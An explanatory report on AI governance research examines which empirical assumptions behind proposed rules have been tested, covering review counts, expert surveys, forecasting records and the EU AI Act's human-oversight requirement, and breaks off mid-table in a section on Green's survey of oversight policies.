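# How much AI governance research rests on untested empirical assumptions

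## What an untested assumption is in a governance proposal

AI governance research studies how law, technical standards, company policy and treaties should control artificial intelligence. Academics and think tanks such as Chatham House in London write much of it, and the companies that build AI systems publish policy papers of their own. Usually an author describes a problem, proposes a rule and explains why the rule would help. Legislators also hear arguments of this kind in person. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute, reports that 102 witnesses on AI appeared at US congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Of the 2025 witnesses, 37% came from industry and 15% from academia.

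Some of the rules that researchers once proposed are now law. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. In the United States, states have acted first. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Both laws have passed and take effect at the start of 2027.

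### Value judgements, readings of the law and empirical assumptions

An empirical assumption is a factual claim that must be true for a proposal to work and that observation could show to be false. Suppose someone proposes requiring banks to explain every automated loan refusal. Supporters will assume that applicants can use the explanation to spot a mistake, which is an empirical assumption. They will probably also believe that applicants deserve reasons, but that is a value judgement, which no experiment could refute. They may add that consumer-credit law already requires lenders to give reasons, but that is an interpretation of the law, which lawyers settle using statutes and cases.

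A quick test of whether a claim is empirical is to ask whether data would change an opponent's mind. The test is harder to apply in practice because authors rarely label their claims. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) raises the same problem with value judgements. It presents an AI-powered tool for comparing policies, partly because existing AI tools rarely make their normative assumptions visible.

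Governance proposals also leave empirical assumptions unstated, often when making a comparison. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, points to proposals that call for human oversight because AI is not fully reliable. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that a human checker would improve the result, which AI's unreliability alone does not establish.

An unstated assumption can be tested once someone writes it down. For example, *Prompt Governance?* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind policy on system instructions, the text a developer gives a model to steer its behaviour. The first is that people can infer intent from the text, and the second is that they can accurately predict from it what the model will do. Neither turned out to hold reliably.

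### Holland Michel on assumptions in AI policy

Arthur Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for Chatham House, made such assumptions his subject. He reviewed national AI strategies, policy documents, bills, technical literature and critical commentary, and drew on an expert roundtable that Chatham House held in March 2022. He then picked out four assumptions that he thought had gone particularly unchallenged:

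- AI is "intelligent", with unlimited potential to do any task that ordinarily requires human intelligence.
- More data makes for better AI, so states should collect and share as much relevant data as they can.
- AI development is a race, which states must win by deploying AI more widely and quickly than their rivals.
- Engineers can encode ethical principles into AI.

Only the claim about data is a plain empirical assumption. Holland Michel answers it with evidence that a medical system trained on one hospital's patients may do worse at a hospital elsewhere in the same country. A large national data store therefore does not guarantee a useful product. The race claim is partly factual and partly a choice about what counts as success, and the dispute over ethical AI is largely about what "ethical" means. He therefore uses "assumption" more broadly than the definition above, and evidence could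 not settle all four of his cases.

He still wants policymakers to make assumptions. Any policy for a new technology depends on some assumption about what the technology will do, and in the recommendations on Chatham House's website he advises policymakers not to shy away from making one. His example of a useful assumption is that all AI systems are liable to show bias against certain groups. There are exceptions, but the assumption keeps drafters from forgetting that a system might be biased.

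Holland Michel argues that an assumption does harm when its holders refuse to engage with contrary evidence, and that the risk grows with the gap between the assumption and the facts. He also worries that the dominant assumptions tend to serve a narrow and powerful set of interests. One of his cases is Ireland's national AI strategy, which treated the possible gains from risk-assessment algorithms in bail and sentencing and the ethical concerns about them as evenly matched. He saw ample proof of harm and only patchy evidence of benefit. He recommends stating assumptions openly as assumptions and working out what would be lost if they proved wrong. For instance, a government whose plan depends on steady growth in AI performance could estimate its losses if performance stopped improving.

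The advice also applies to sceptics such as Holland Michel. In April 2023 he wrote that companies had not yet deployed autonomous vehicles at scale and that AI had only imitated narrow facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks. Progress in AI has since made both statements out of date, so any assessment of the evidence in this field should say when it was made.

### The causal chain from rule to harm

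The empirical assumptions in a proposal usually form a causal chain. The rule must change what companies do, that change must alter how their AI systems behave, and the new behaviour must reduce harm. This chain adds the behaviour of AI systems to a simpler model of pollution law in *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004), in which a policy changes the behaviour of businesses or individuals and that change improves the environment or public health. The extra step is necessary because a company can file every document and hire every auditor a rule requires without changing how its AI system behaves.

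Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, separates three things that an evaluator of regulation might measure: the regulator's activity, the behaviour of the regulated parties, and the final outcome. Bennear and Coglianese give the example of an enforcement drive. It may well increase the number of enforcement actions, but an evaluator would still want to know whether pollution fell. The OECD likewise distinguishes improvements in the behaviour of regulated companies, which it calls intermediate outcomes, from improvements in environmental conditions, which it calls final outcomes. For an AI law, the three measures might be the number of inspections, the share of companies that run the required tests, and the number of people whom AI systems injure or wrongly refuse a benefit.

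Activity is the easiest to count but the least informative to an evaluator, so an essay in The Regulatory Review recommends indicators that track the ultimate problem whenever possible.

Even good outcome data can't show on their own whether a rule worked, because outcomes can improve for unrelated reasons. Bennear and Coglianese illustrate this with the economist Michael Greenstone's study of the US Clean Air Act. The Act put stricter rules on counties that missed the standard for sulfur dioxide, and concentrations then fell faster in those counties than elsewhere. But once Greenstone controlled for other differences between counties, such as income, employment and population, the stricter rules accounted for only a small decrease that was generally not statistically significant.

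Not everyone thinks regulators should have to run this kind of analysis. In *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence*, Coglianese (2015) quotes Malcolm Sparrow, another expert on regulation, as saying that agencies need not feel obligated to prove causality. Coglianese concedes that causal evaluation is too hard to do for everything, so someone has to choose which outcomes to evaluate. That seems reasonable for an agency with a budget. A researcher who recommends a new rule to other governments is in a different position, because the recommendation rests on the claim that the rule causes the improvement.

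### What governance indices measure

Most international indices that rank countries on AI governance record laws, strategies and capacity rather than outcomes.

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, score 135 countries on 38 indicators. Before any penalty, 60% of a country's score comes from government initiatives and policy frameworks such as laws, strategies and guidelines. A country can earn up to 22 points on each of 17 policy topics, including up to 12 for the type of document and at most half a point for a provision for monitoring and evaluation. One component, a penalty applied to 35 countries, records events in the world. A country loses 4% of its score for one documented case of its government deploying an AI system that poses unacceptable risks, and up to 10% for four or more. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that their index does not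 directly assess whether governance measures achieve their objectives, and that it does not measure the effects of AI systems on human rights or society.

Most of the other indices they list measure different things. Tortoise Media ranks national AI capacity, Oxford Insights ranks governments' readiness to use AI, and the International Monetary Fund ranks countries' preparedness to adopt it. Stanford HAI warns that its data on national strategies show "policy intent rather than actual progress". Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) covers the G20 countries and includes a similar warning that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

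A high rank may not even mean that a country has binding rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares a composite ranking of national weight in AI governance with the legal provisions each jurisdiction has produced. France and Germany rank at or near the top, yet neither has a binding domestic law that imposes duties on general-purpose AI, while Brazil ranks twelfth and has three in force. The EU AI Act weakens this contrast because it already binds companies in France and Germany, which leaves both governments less reason to legislate. Still, such a ranking can show at most that a rule exists, which is the first step in the causal chain, and not whether the rule works.

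### Grading the claims in a one-sentence proposal

In this report, an empirical assumption is *untested* if there are no relevant data, *indirectly tested* if the data come from another field or from a stand-in measure, and *directly tested* if there are data on the claim itself. Stand-in measures are common and often sensible. Bennear and Coglianese note that the health effects of toxic chemicals are hard to measure because exposure varies with geography, age and activity, so an evaluator may have to measure emissions instead.

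The invented proposal "High-risk systems must be independently tested every year" depends on at least six factual claims being true, although it sounds like a single idea.

| Claim | Link in the chain | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies admit that their systems are high-risk and submit them for testing | Rule to conduct | Indirectly tested | Compliance with rules in other fields, such as pollution control |
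| Testers report bad results about the companies that pay them | Rule to conduct | Indirectly tested | Experience with auditors in accounting |
| Companies repair the faults that testers find | Conduct to system behaviour | Indirectly tested | Studies of how firms respond when they must disclose pollution |
| A system performs in use as it performed in the test | Conduct to system behaviour | Directly tested, often false | Failures of machine-learning systems after deployment, which Holland Michel reviews |
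| Systems and their surroundings change slowly enough for a yearly test | Conduct to system behaviour | Indirectly tested | Evidence that performance declines as conditions change, though not of how often to test |
| The repaired faults are ones that would have hurt people | System behaviour to harm | Untested | None for an invented rule |

The grades are rough, and a specialist in any row's subject might dispute its grade. For example, the evidence that test results fail to carry over predates 2023 and comes mostly from systems narrower than today's general-purpose models, so a proposal about current models would need new data.

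The number of claims matters as well as their grades. If each of the six had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53% ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). This estimate is too pessimistic in that a rule can do some good even if a claim is only partly true, but it also assumes 90% confidence in each claim, which few people would have if nobody had checked it. A researcher can also test all six claims together by comparing the harm in places with and without the rule, although if the rule doesn't reduce harm, the comparison won't show which claim was false.

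A claim's grade describes the evidence about it, not whether it is true. In the table, the claim with the most direct evidence is also the most doubtful. An untested claim may be very likely, and people often act on likely claims. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency phased lead out of gasoline based on forecasts. Risk assessment had connected lead exposure with children's cognitive development, and the agency estimated that the benefits would be more than three times the cost of compliance. Those forecasts were well grounded, but nobody had yet observed the rule's effects.

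Some claims also cannot be tested directly in advance. Nobody can observe whether companies will relabel their systems to escape a testing law until the law exists, so no proposal could provide direct evidence on that point before adoption. This is part of the reason people disagree about whether law should wait for proof. But adopting a rule produces the missing evidence only if someone arranges to collect it. According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, fewer than half of its member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules when they design them.

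## Which methods AI governance research uses and what each can show

Nobody appears to have counted how many empirical assumptions in AI governance research remain untested. Several reviewers have counted something related, usually how many papers contain any data. In the most direct of these counts, just under a third of the papers do. That share overstates how much testing is done, because most of the data come from interviews, workshops and case studies.

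### Counts of empirical papers

The 31% figure comes from *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024). They searched for English-language academic papers on AI governance from 2013 to 2023 and narrowed 2,918 papers to 61, of which 19 were empirical and 42 discussed existing literature. The guidelines they followed centre on empirical studies, but they found so few that they widened their criteria to include other kinds of paper. The 31% therefore partly reflects how far they widened the criteria.

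*Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) is a review of reviews. The team started with 55 articles from two computing libraries and kept nine. Most of the nine emphasised principles such as transparency, and few described mechanisms that a company could adopt. The paper calls for empirical validation of governance practices but doesn't report what share of studies already include it. One person did all the screening. Nine reviews from computing libraries also can't show much about research in law or political science.

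Another review, *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025), included only empirical studies of how public bodies put principles for responsible AI into practice. Gagua and colleagues found 1,301 documents in a March 2024 search and kept 21. They excluded papers for being off topic as well as for not being empirical, so the 1.6% they kept doesn't measure how much of the field is empirical. Nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia, and they note that most research of this kind covers one or a few cases.

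*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) reports the smallest share. It screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, for evaluations of AI systems doing foreign-policy work and found 12, or about 0.015%. Five of these used realistic settings, for example to test whether language models escalate a simulated crisis, and seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy. Most machine-learning papers have no reason to mention diplomacy, so it is fairer to compare the 12 with the 413 papers the review found on nearby subjects such as cyber operations and negotiation.

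Pozniak and Sania's count of 12 evaluations may also be too low. They used language models to help sort the records, then audited 500 that their keyword search would have excluded and found no missed evaluations. If those 500 were a random sample, the miss rate could be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or roughly 470 of the 78,600 or so records outside the group they examined closely. The real number is probably far smaller, but an audit of 500 is too small to establish that. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments may have run evaluations in secret.

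### Why "empirical" rarely means that someone tested a rule

Batool and colleagues count case studies, qualitative studies, surveys and workshops as empirical. That is a normal use of the word, but these studies differ widely in how much they can show about whether a rule reduces harm. For example, a study based on interviews with twenty compliance officers about a new audit requirement would count as empirical. The interviews may show that audits take three months and that senior managers ignore the results, but they won't show how many faults the audits removed or whether fewer people came to harm.

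The counts also can't be combined into a percentage for the whole field, because the reviewers sampled different literatures. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues, 2022) covers 73 journal articles from 2016 to 2020, and its sample excludes any article that did not propose ways to regulate AI. Both this review and the one by Batool and colleagues exclude reports, so neither could have included Holland Michel's Chatham House paper or most of what think tanks and AI companies publish.

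A deeper problem is that all these reviewers count papers rather than the factual claims each paper depends on. A proposal may depend on six such claims and have good data on only one, so calling the paper "empirical" hides the lack of good data on the other five. A paper labeled "non-empirical" may also rely on excellent evidence from earlier work.

### Doctrinal analysis

Doctrinal analysis is legal research that interprets statutes, cases and principles without collecting data on their effects. One example is Brkan's 2019 article on automated decisions, as summarised by Folberth and colleagues. Brkan separates high-impact decisions, which bind a person and affect their rights, from low-impact ones, which do neither. Decisions about credit, tax returns and employment count as high-impact.

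A badly drafted definition can make a rule ineffective. If the law doesn't cover a bank's loan software, for example, the bank has no duty to change its behaviour. Lawyers are the right people to find such gaps, but reading the statute won't show whether banks comply or whether applicants are better off when they do.

Legal articles usually introduce empirical assumptions when they move from interpreting the law to making recommendations. All 73 articles in the review by Folberth and colleagues describe problems with AI, most prominently violations of rights and technical faults such as opaque decisions. But an author can document a problem thoroughly and still have no evidence that the proposed instrument would fix it.

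### Case studies

Case studies give more direct evidence of what organisations do. Three of the 21 studies that Gagua and colleagues reviewed are about audits of public-sector AI. In the Spanish and Dutch studies, where regulation and capacity were stronger, agencies prepared for audits in ways that improved accountability and fairness but created extra work or shifted responsibility elsewhere. In the Finnish study, where the setting was more fragmented, audits made the work more transparent to outsiders but failed to secure accountability.

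One such case is enough to refute the claim that audits always produce accountability. A good case study can also trace how a rule failed, which a statistical comparison often can't. In Kuziemski and Misuraca's 2020 study, also in the sample, Canada's directive on automated decision-making led agencies to disclose more, but enforcement was weak and biased testing followed. Someone drafting a similar directive could learn that disclosure and good testing need separate attention.

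But three studies are too few to show how often audits become symbolic. They also can't establish that regulatory strength made the difference, because Spain, the Netherlands and Finland differ in many other ways, as do the agencies and systems involved. Gagua and colleagues also had to infer much of the causal explanation themselves, since the original studies rarely described the mechanisms. Case studies are therefore fairly good evidence of how rules can affect conduct, but poor evidence of how they usually do.

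### Analogies with other industries

Researchers often use evidence from an older industry when there is none from AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) want AI companies to share records of how their deployed systems behave, much as financial firms report trades. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand any records. They compare this with US suspicious activity reports, which banks must file with the government about possible crimes. The law protects banks that report in good faith from civil liability and penalises those that don't report.

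The comparison helps show that such a scheme is possible, because large firms such as banks already hand over sensitive records under legal protection. It is much weaker evidence that the scheme would reduce harm, because Strauss and colleagues describe the duties and penalties in banking but not how much crime the reports prevent. Even if there were evidence that bank reports prevent crime, reporting might work less well for AI, because a suspicious bank transfer may be easier to recognise than a conversation in which a chatbot slowly worsens someone's delusions.

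An analogy therefore counts as "indirectly tested" only if someone measured the practice's effect in the original industry. Showing that aviation uses a practice and is safe doesn't meet that standard, because airlines use many practices at once and the safety could come from the others.

### Formal models

In a formal model, a researcher writes down what companies want and know, then works out mathematically what they would do. The best-known example in AI governance is the race model, in which competing teams neglect safety to finish first.

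A much simpler invented model illustrates the method. Suppose a law requires a company to test its system, and testing costs $c$. If the company skips the test, the regulator catches it with probability $p$ and imposes a fine $F$. A company that cares only about money will comply when

$$c < pF$$

If the test costs \$2 million and the fine is \$10 million, the company complies only if it expects the regulator to catch it more than 20% of the time. Doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. But if the test also delays a product launch, at a cost of another \$30 million, the cost of complying, $c$, rises to \$32 million. The company then won't comply even if it is certain to be caught, because paying the fine is cheaper.

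The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish the true values of $c$ and $p$ or that managers think this way. Some would comply to protect their reputation or because they think they should obey the law. The model is mainly useful for identifying what to measure, which here is the cost of delay and the chance that a regulator notices a missing test. It covers the link from rule to conduct, but not the later links from conduct to system behaviour and from there to harm.

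### Expert opinion

When there are no data on a practice, researchers often ask experts about it. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 (55.4%) responded, rating up to 50 statements about what the companies should do.

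On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each practice, and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Even the least popular practice, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, scored slightly above neutral on average.

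Schuett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their survey. They chose the experts by hand, favouring people with a record in AGI safety and governance. About half the respondents (25) worked at AI laboratories, and this group agreed with the survey's statements more than academics or people from civil society did. The statements were abstract, which probably raised agreement, and respondents could not explain their ratings. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or less than 15 seconds a rating. A quarter of those who answered the item on enterprise risk management chose "I don't know", and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many did not know the term.

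This agreement would not show that the practices work even if the sample were larger. Someone might agree that companies should commission outside audits because the public deserves independent scrutiny, because audits seem cheap, or because outside auditors will find faults that developers miss. Only the last reason is an empirical assumption about whether audits work, and the ratings don't show how many respondents held it. Those who did had little evidence for it, because outside audits of frontier models had barely begun in early 2023.

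The survey was meant to help identify best practices. Schuett and colleagues describe a path on which companies try different mechanisms, best practices emerge, standard-setters adopt them, and legislators write the standards into law. A practice could become law this way without anyone measuring whether it reduces harm. A legislator can cite the 98% to show that informed people would support an audit rule, and the support from laboratory staff is weak evidence that companies would not fight one, but neither is evidence about what auditors would find.

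A better survey would ask for predictions, such as the probability that an outside audit of a given model will find a serious fault its developer missed. Researchers could then compare the predictions with the results.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Experts make predictions like this about AI capabilities, and their record is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

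Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of \$90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached \$100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

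Forecasters did better over shorter periods and on some other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

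Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, described an unusually fast route to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts, because most other forecasters had expected far less progress.

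The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 panellists' answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The spring survey also asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the evaluation group METR had reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

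The same panel's median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. The definition is demanding, since an affordable system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Still, a government planning around 2050 should probably also plan for a much earlier date, because forecasters have often expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did.

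The errors mostly went in the same direction, so a bigger panel would not have cancelled them out. Governance experts who read the same papers and talk to the same people can also share a mistake, so the agreement of 51 experts about audits may reflect far fewer than 51 independent judgements. Forecasters can learn from their errors because they see outcomes within months. Todd traced his early errors to two habits, including giving too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected them. Experts who recommended outside audits in 2023 have had no comparable feedback.

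Policy questions, such as how much harm will fall if a country adopts a rule, are also harder to score than questions about benchmarks because they are conditional. Once the country adopts the rule, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. It would therefore be premature to fill the gaps in governance research by asking a forecasting system instead of an expert panel.

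### Whether the tools that policies assume exist

Some assumptions are about technology rather than how companies will behave. A law that requires companies to remove bias from their data can work only if there is a way to do it. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares such requirements with what research could deliver at the time. It covers the EU AI Act, two White House documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110) and two sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media.

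They found gaps in every area they examined:

- Rules on biased data presuppose a definition of fairness, and researchers had no agreed one.
- Rules on privacy presuppose that developers can stop a language model from revealing personal information in its training data. No robust method existed against deliberate attacks.
- Giving people control over their data presupposes that they can find out how it influenced a model, which was difficult without access to the model.
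- Requirements to report large training runs presuppose that a regulator can detect one that a company hides. There was no method for doing so.
- Requirements to test for risks presuppose suitable tests. For many risks there were none, and for others it was unclear what the tests measured.
- Rules on synthetic media presuppose reliable detection. Watermarking had advanced, but detecting AI-generated content without a watermark remained difficult.

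This kind of review gives direct evidence on the link from conduct to system behaviour. It can be decisive when it finds that the required technique doesn't exist, because even a company that wants to comply then can't. If the technique does exist, companies may still ignore it. But a missing technique may be a reason to pass the rule, if the legal duty leads companies to pay for the research.

Part of the comparison is out of date because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the US reporting requirements that Reuel and colleagues examined. In Europe the problem became more pressing once the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, because providers of the most powerful models must now evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Research on technical AI governance has also grown, and the field held its second workshop at ICML, a leading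 machine-learning conference, in 2026. But the growth is uneven. Pozniak and Sania found that, in foreign policy, there is far more work on testing systems than on verifying developers' claims, securing models or giving outsiders access.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison item by item, so its conclusions are a poor guide to what is possible now. Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't show what is possible either. A model that solves research mathematics may help invent a way to detect hidden training runs, but someone still has to build the detector and check that it works.

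### Quantitative work and the shortage of data on deployed systems

Quantitative research ranges from counting documents to comparing places with and without a law, and what it can show depends on what the researcher measures. The tool in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, for example, scores AI policies on how strongly they emphasise goals such as national security or civil rights. The scores describe a policy's text, and the paper says they don't assess effectiveness. A war-game experiment with language models provides evidence about how AI systems behave. A comparison like Greenstone's study of the Clean Air Act can test the whole chain from a law to its effects at once.

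That last kind of study needs outcome data, and companies hold most of the relevant data for AI. To find out how much research addresses risks in real use, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. A language model classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Strauss and colleagues separately searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

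Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic papers matched. After adjustment for shared authorship, eight corporate papers covered misinformation, nine covered medical settings and six covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers, corporate or academic, covered addiction or relationships between users and chatbots, although families had already sued one chatbot company over teenagers' self-harm.

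The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so nobody would expect it to be close to 100%. A keyword search also misses papers. The search terms listed for medicine cover hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, but not patients or diagnosis. The sample leaves out system cards, the documents companies publish about the risks of new models. The search can count papers that mention hospitals but don't study a system that any hospital uses.

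Strauss and colleagues did a rougher but more relevant check, using two AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation. Only about 15% to 35% of these papers dealt substantially with systems in use. The range is approximate because the models left many papers unclassified. It was similar for companies and universities.

Even with these faults, the pattern matters for governance proposals. Companies test models heavily before release, so evidence on how systems behave in the laboratory keeps accumulating. The final link in the chain, from system behaviour to harm, depends on what happens after release. Companies hold logs of this use, and Strauss and colleagues argue that they have good commercial and legal reasons not to publish them. An outside researcher who wants to know whether a safety rule reduced harm may have to rely on news reports and a few public collections of chats. Tests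 of this link are therefore scarce partly because researchers lack access to data, and telling governance scholars to be more empirical won't fix that.

### A design for a better count

A team could measure how much of the field depends on untested assumptions by counting claims instead of papers. It would first list documents from 2023 to 2026 that recommend at least one specific rule, standard, company policy or treaty. The list should cover law and policy journals, computer science papers, think-tank reports and papers from AI companies. The team would then draw 100 documents at random from each of these groups, 400 in total. Two people should screen each document for eligibility. Folberth and colleagues had one person remove most of their 3,461 search results by title, which was practical but left nobody to catch that person's mistakes.

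Two coders would then read each document separately. They write its main proposal in one sentence and list the factual claims that must be true for it to work, with at least one for each link in the causal chain and no more than six in total. Without a limit, a coder who likes splitting claims could double the number of untested ones. Value judgements and interpretations of law stay off the list. For each claim the team would fill in a record like this invented one:

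| Field | What the team records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The rule and who must follow it | Developers of frontier models must hire an outside auditor every year |
| Claim | A statement that data could contradict | Auditors find serious faults that developers missed |
| Link | The step in the causal chain | Conduct to system behaviour |
| Wording | Stated or unstated in the document | Unstated |
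| Evidence cited | What the author offers for the claim | A comparison with financial auditing, without data |
| Evidence found | The best test that a search turns up, and the date | A study of outside audits of hospital software |
| Grade | Untested, indirectly tested or directly tested | Indirectly tested |
| Result | Supports, contradicts or mixed | Mixed |

At five claims per document, the sample would contain about 2,000 claims. Claims from the same document tend to resemble each other, so if the correlation within documents is 0.2, the sample would carry only as much information as about $2{,}000 / (1 + 4 \times 0.2) \approx 1{,}100$ independent claims. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points overall and 6 within each group, and the overall margin would widen somewhat once the team weighted the groups by their true size. That is precise enough to tell whether a quarter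 or half of the claims are untested.

Coders can disagree in two ways, and the team should report both. They may find different claims. If one coder lists five, the other lists four and three match, they share only half of the six distinct claims. They may also find the same claim and grade it differently. A standard measure for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

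Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 80% of claims, and each grades 60% as untested, 30% as indirectly tested and 10% as directly tested. Chance agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$, so kappa is about 0.63, which is usable but not impressive. If a pilot on 40 documents gave a much lower kappa, the team should rewrite its instructions and try again on new documents.

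Searching for existing tests would take the most time. Many documents make the same assumptions, so the team can group identical claims and search once for each. Ben Green's survey of policies that require human oversight shows how widely a single assumption can spread. For each distinct claim, someone who doesn't know which documents made it would spend a fixed time, say two hours, searching the same databases and saving the search terms. A second person would repeat a tenth of the searches to estimate how many tests the first one missed. Calling a claim "untested" would then mean that a search with an estimated miss rate had found no test of it.

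Language models could speed up the screening, provided people check a large random sample of the rejected documents. Letting the models do the grading would be riskier. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns that the output of commercial models varies with the prompt and the model, so the effect of switching models could be mistaken for a change in the field.

The team should publish both the share of claims for which the paper cites a test and the share for which any test exists. If papers cite tests for 10% of their claims but tests exist for 40%, researchers need to read more widely. If tests exist for only 12%, researchers need to collect more data.

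## Requiring a human to oversee automated decisions

Many AI laws rely on a person to check automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, another law allows it or the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

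To protect against bad decisions, both articles rely on the empirical assumption that a person who can override a system will catch its errors and biases. Researchers have tested this assumption more thoroughly than most in AI governance, and the results are mostly discouraging. But few of the experiments measure how much harm a system does with and without an overseer, which is what matters most for the law.

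### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
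- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The list describes abilities rather than results. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, the overseer must protect fundamental rights as well as catch factual mistakes, so someone checking a hiring system must judge whether its output is fair. Fairness is harder to verify than factual accuracy because people disagree about what the fair outcome would have been. The paper concludes that,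 for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove in a legal dispute that automation bias occurred.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them without changing their content. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the Act's eight high-risk categories, which include hiring and credit. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2028.

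### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, asked whether evidence supports such policies. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and went through academic articles and news stories about AI regulation. He also collected manuals, policies and court cases on two controversial kinds of American risk-scoring tool: those that courts use to assess defendants, and one that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to screen reports of child neglect. His final set of 41 documents contained 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the risk-scoring tools. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasised.

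| Form of oversight | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
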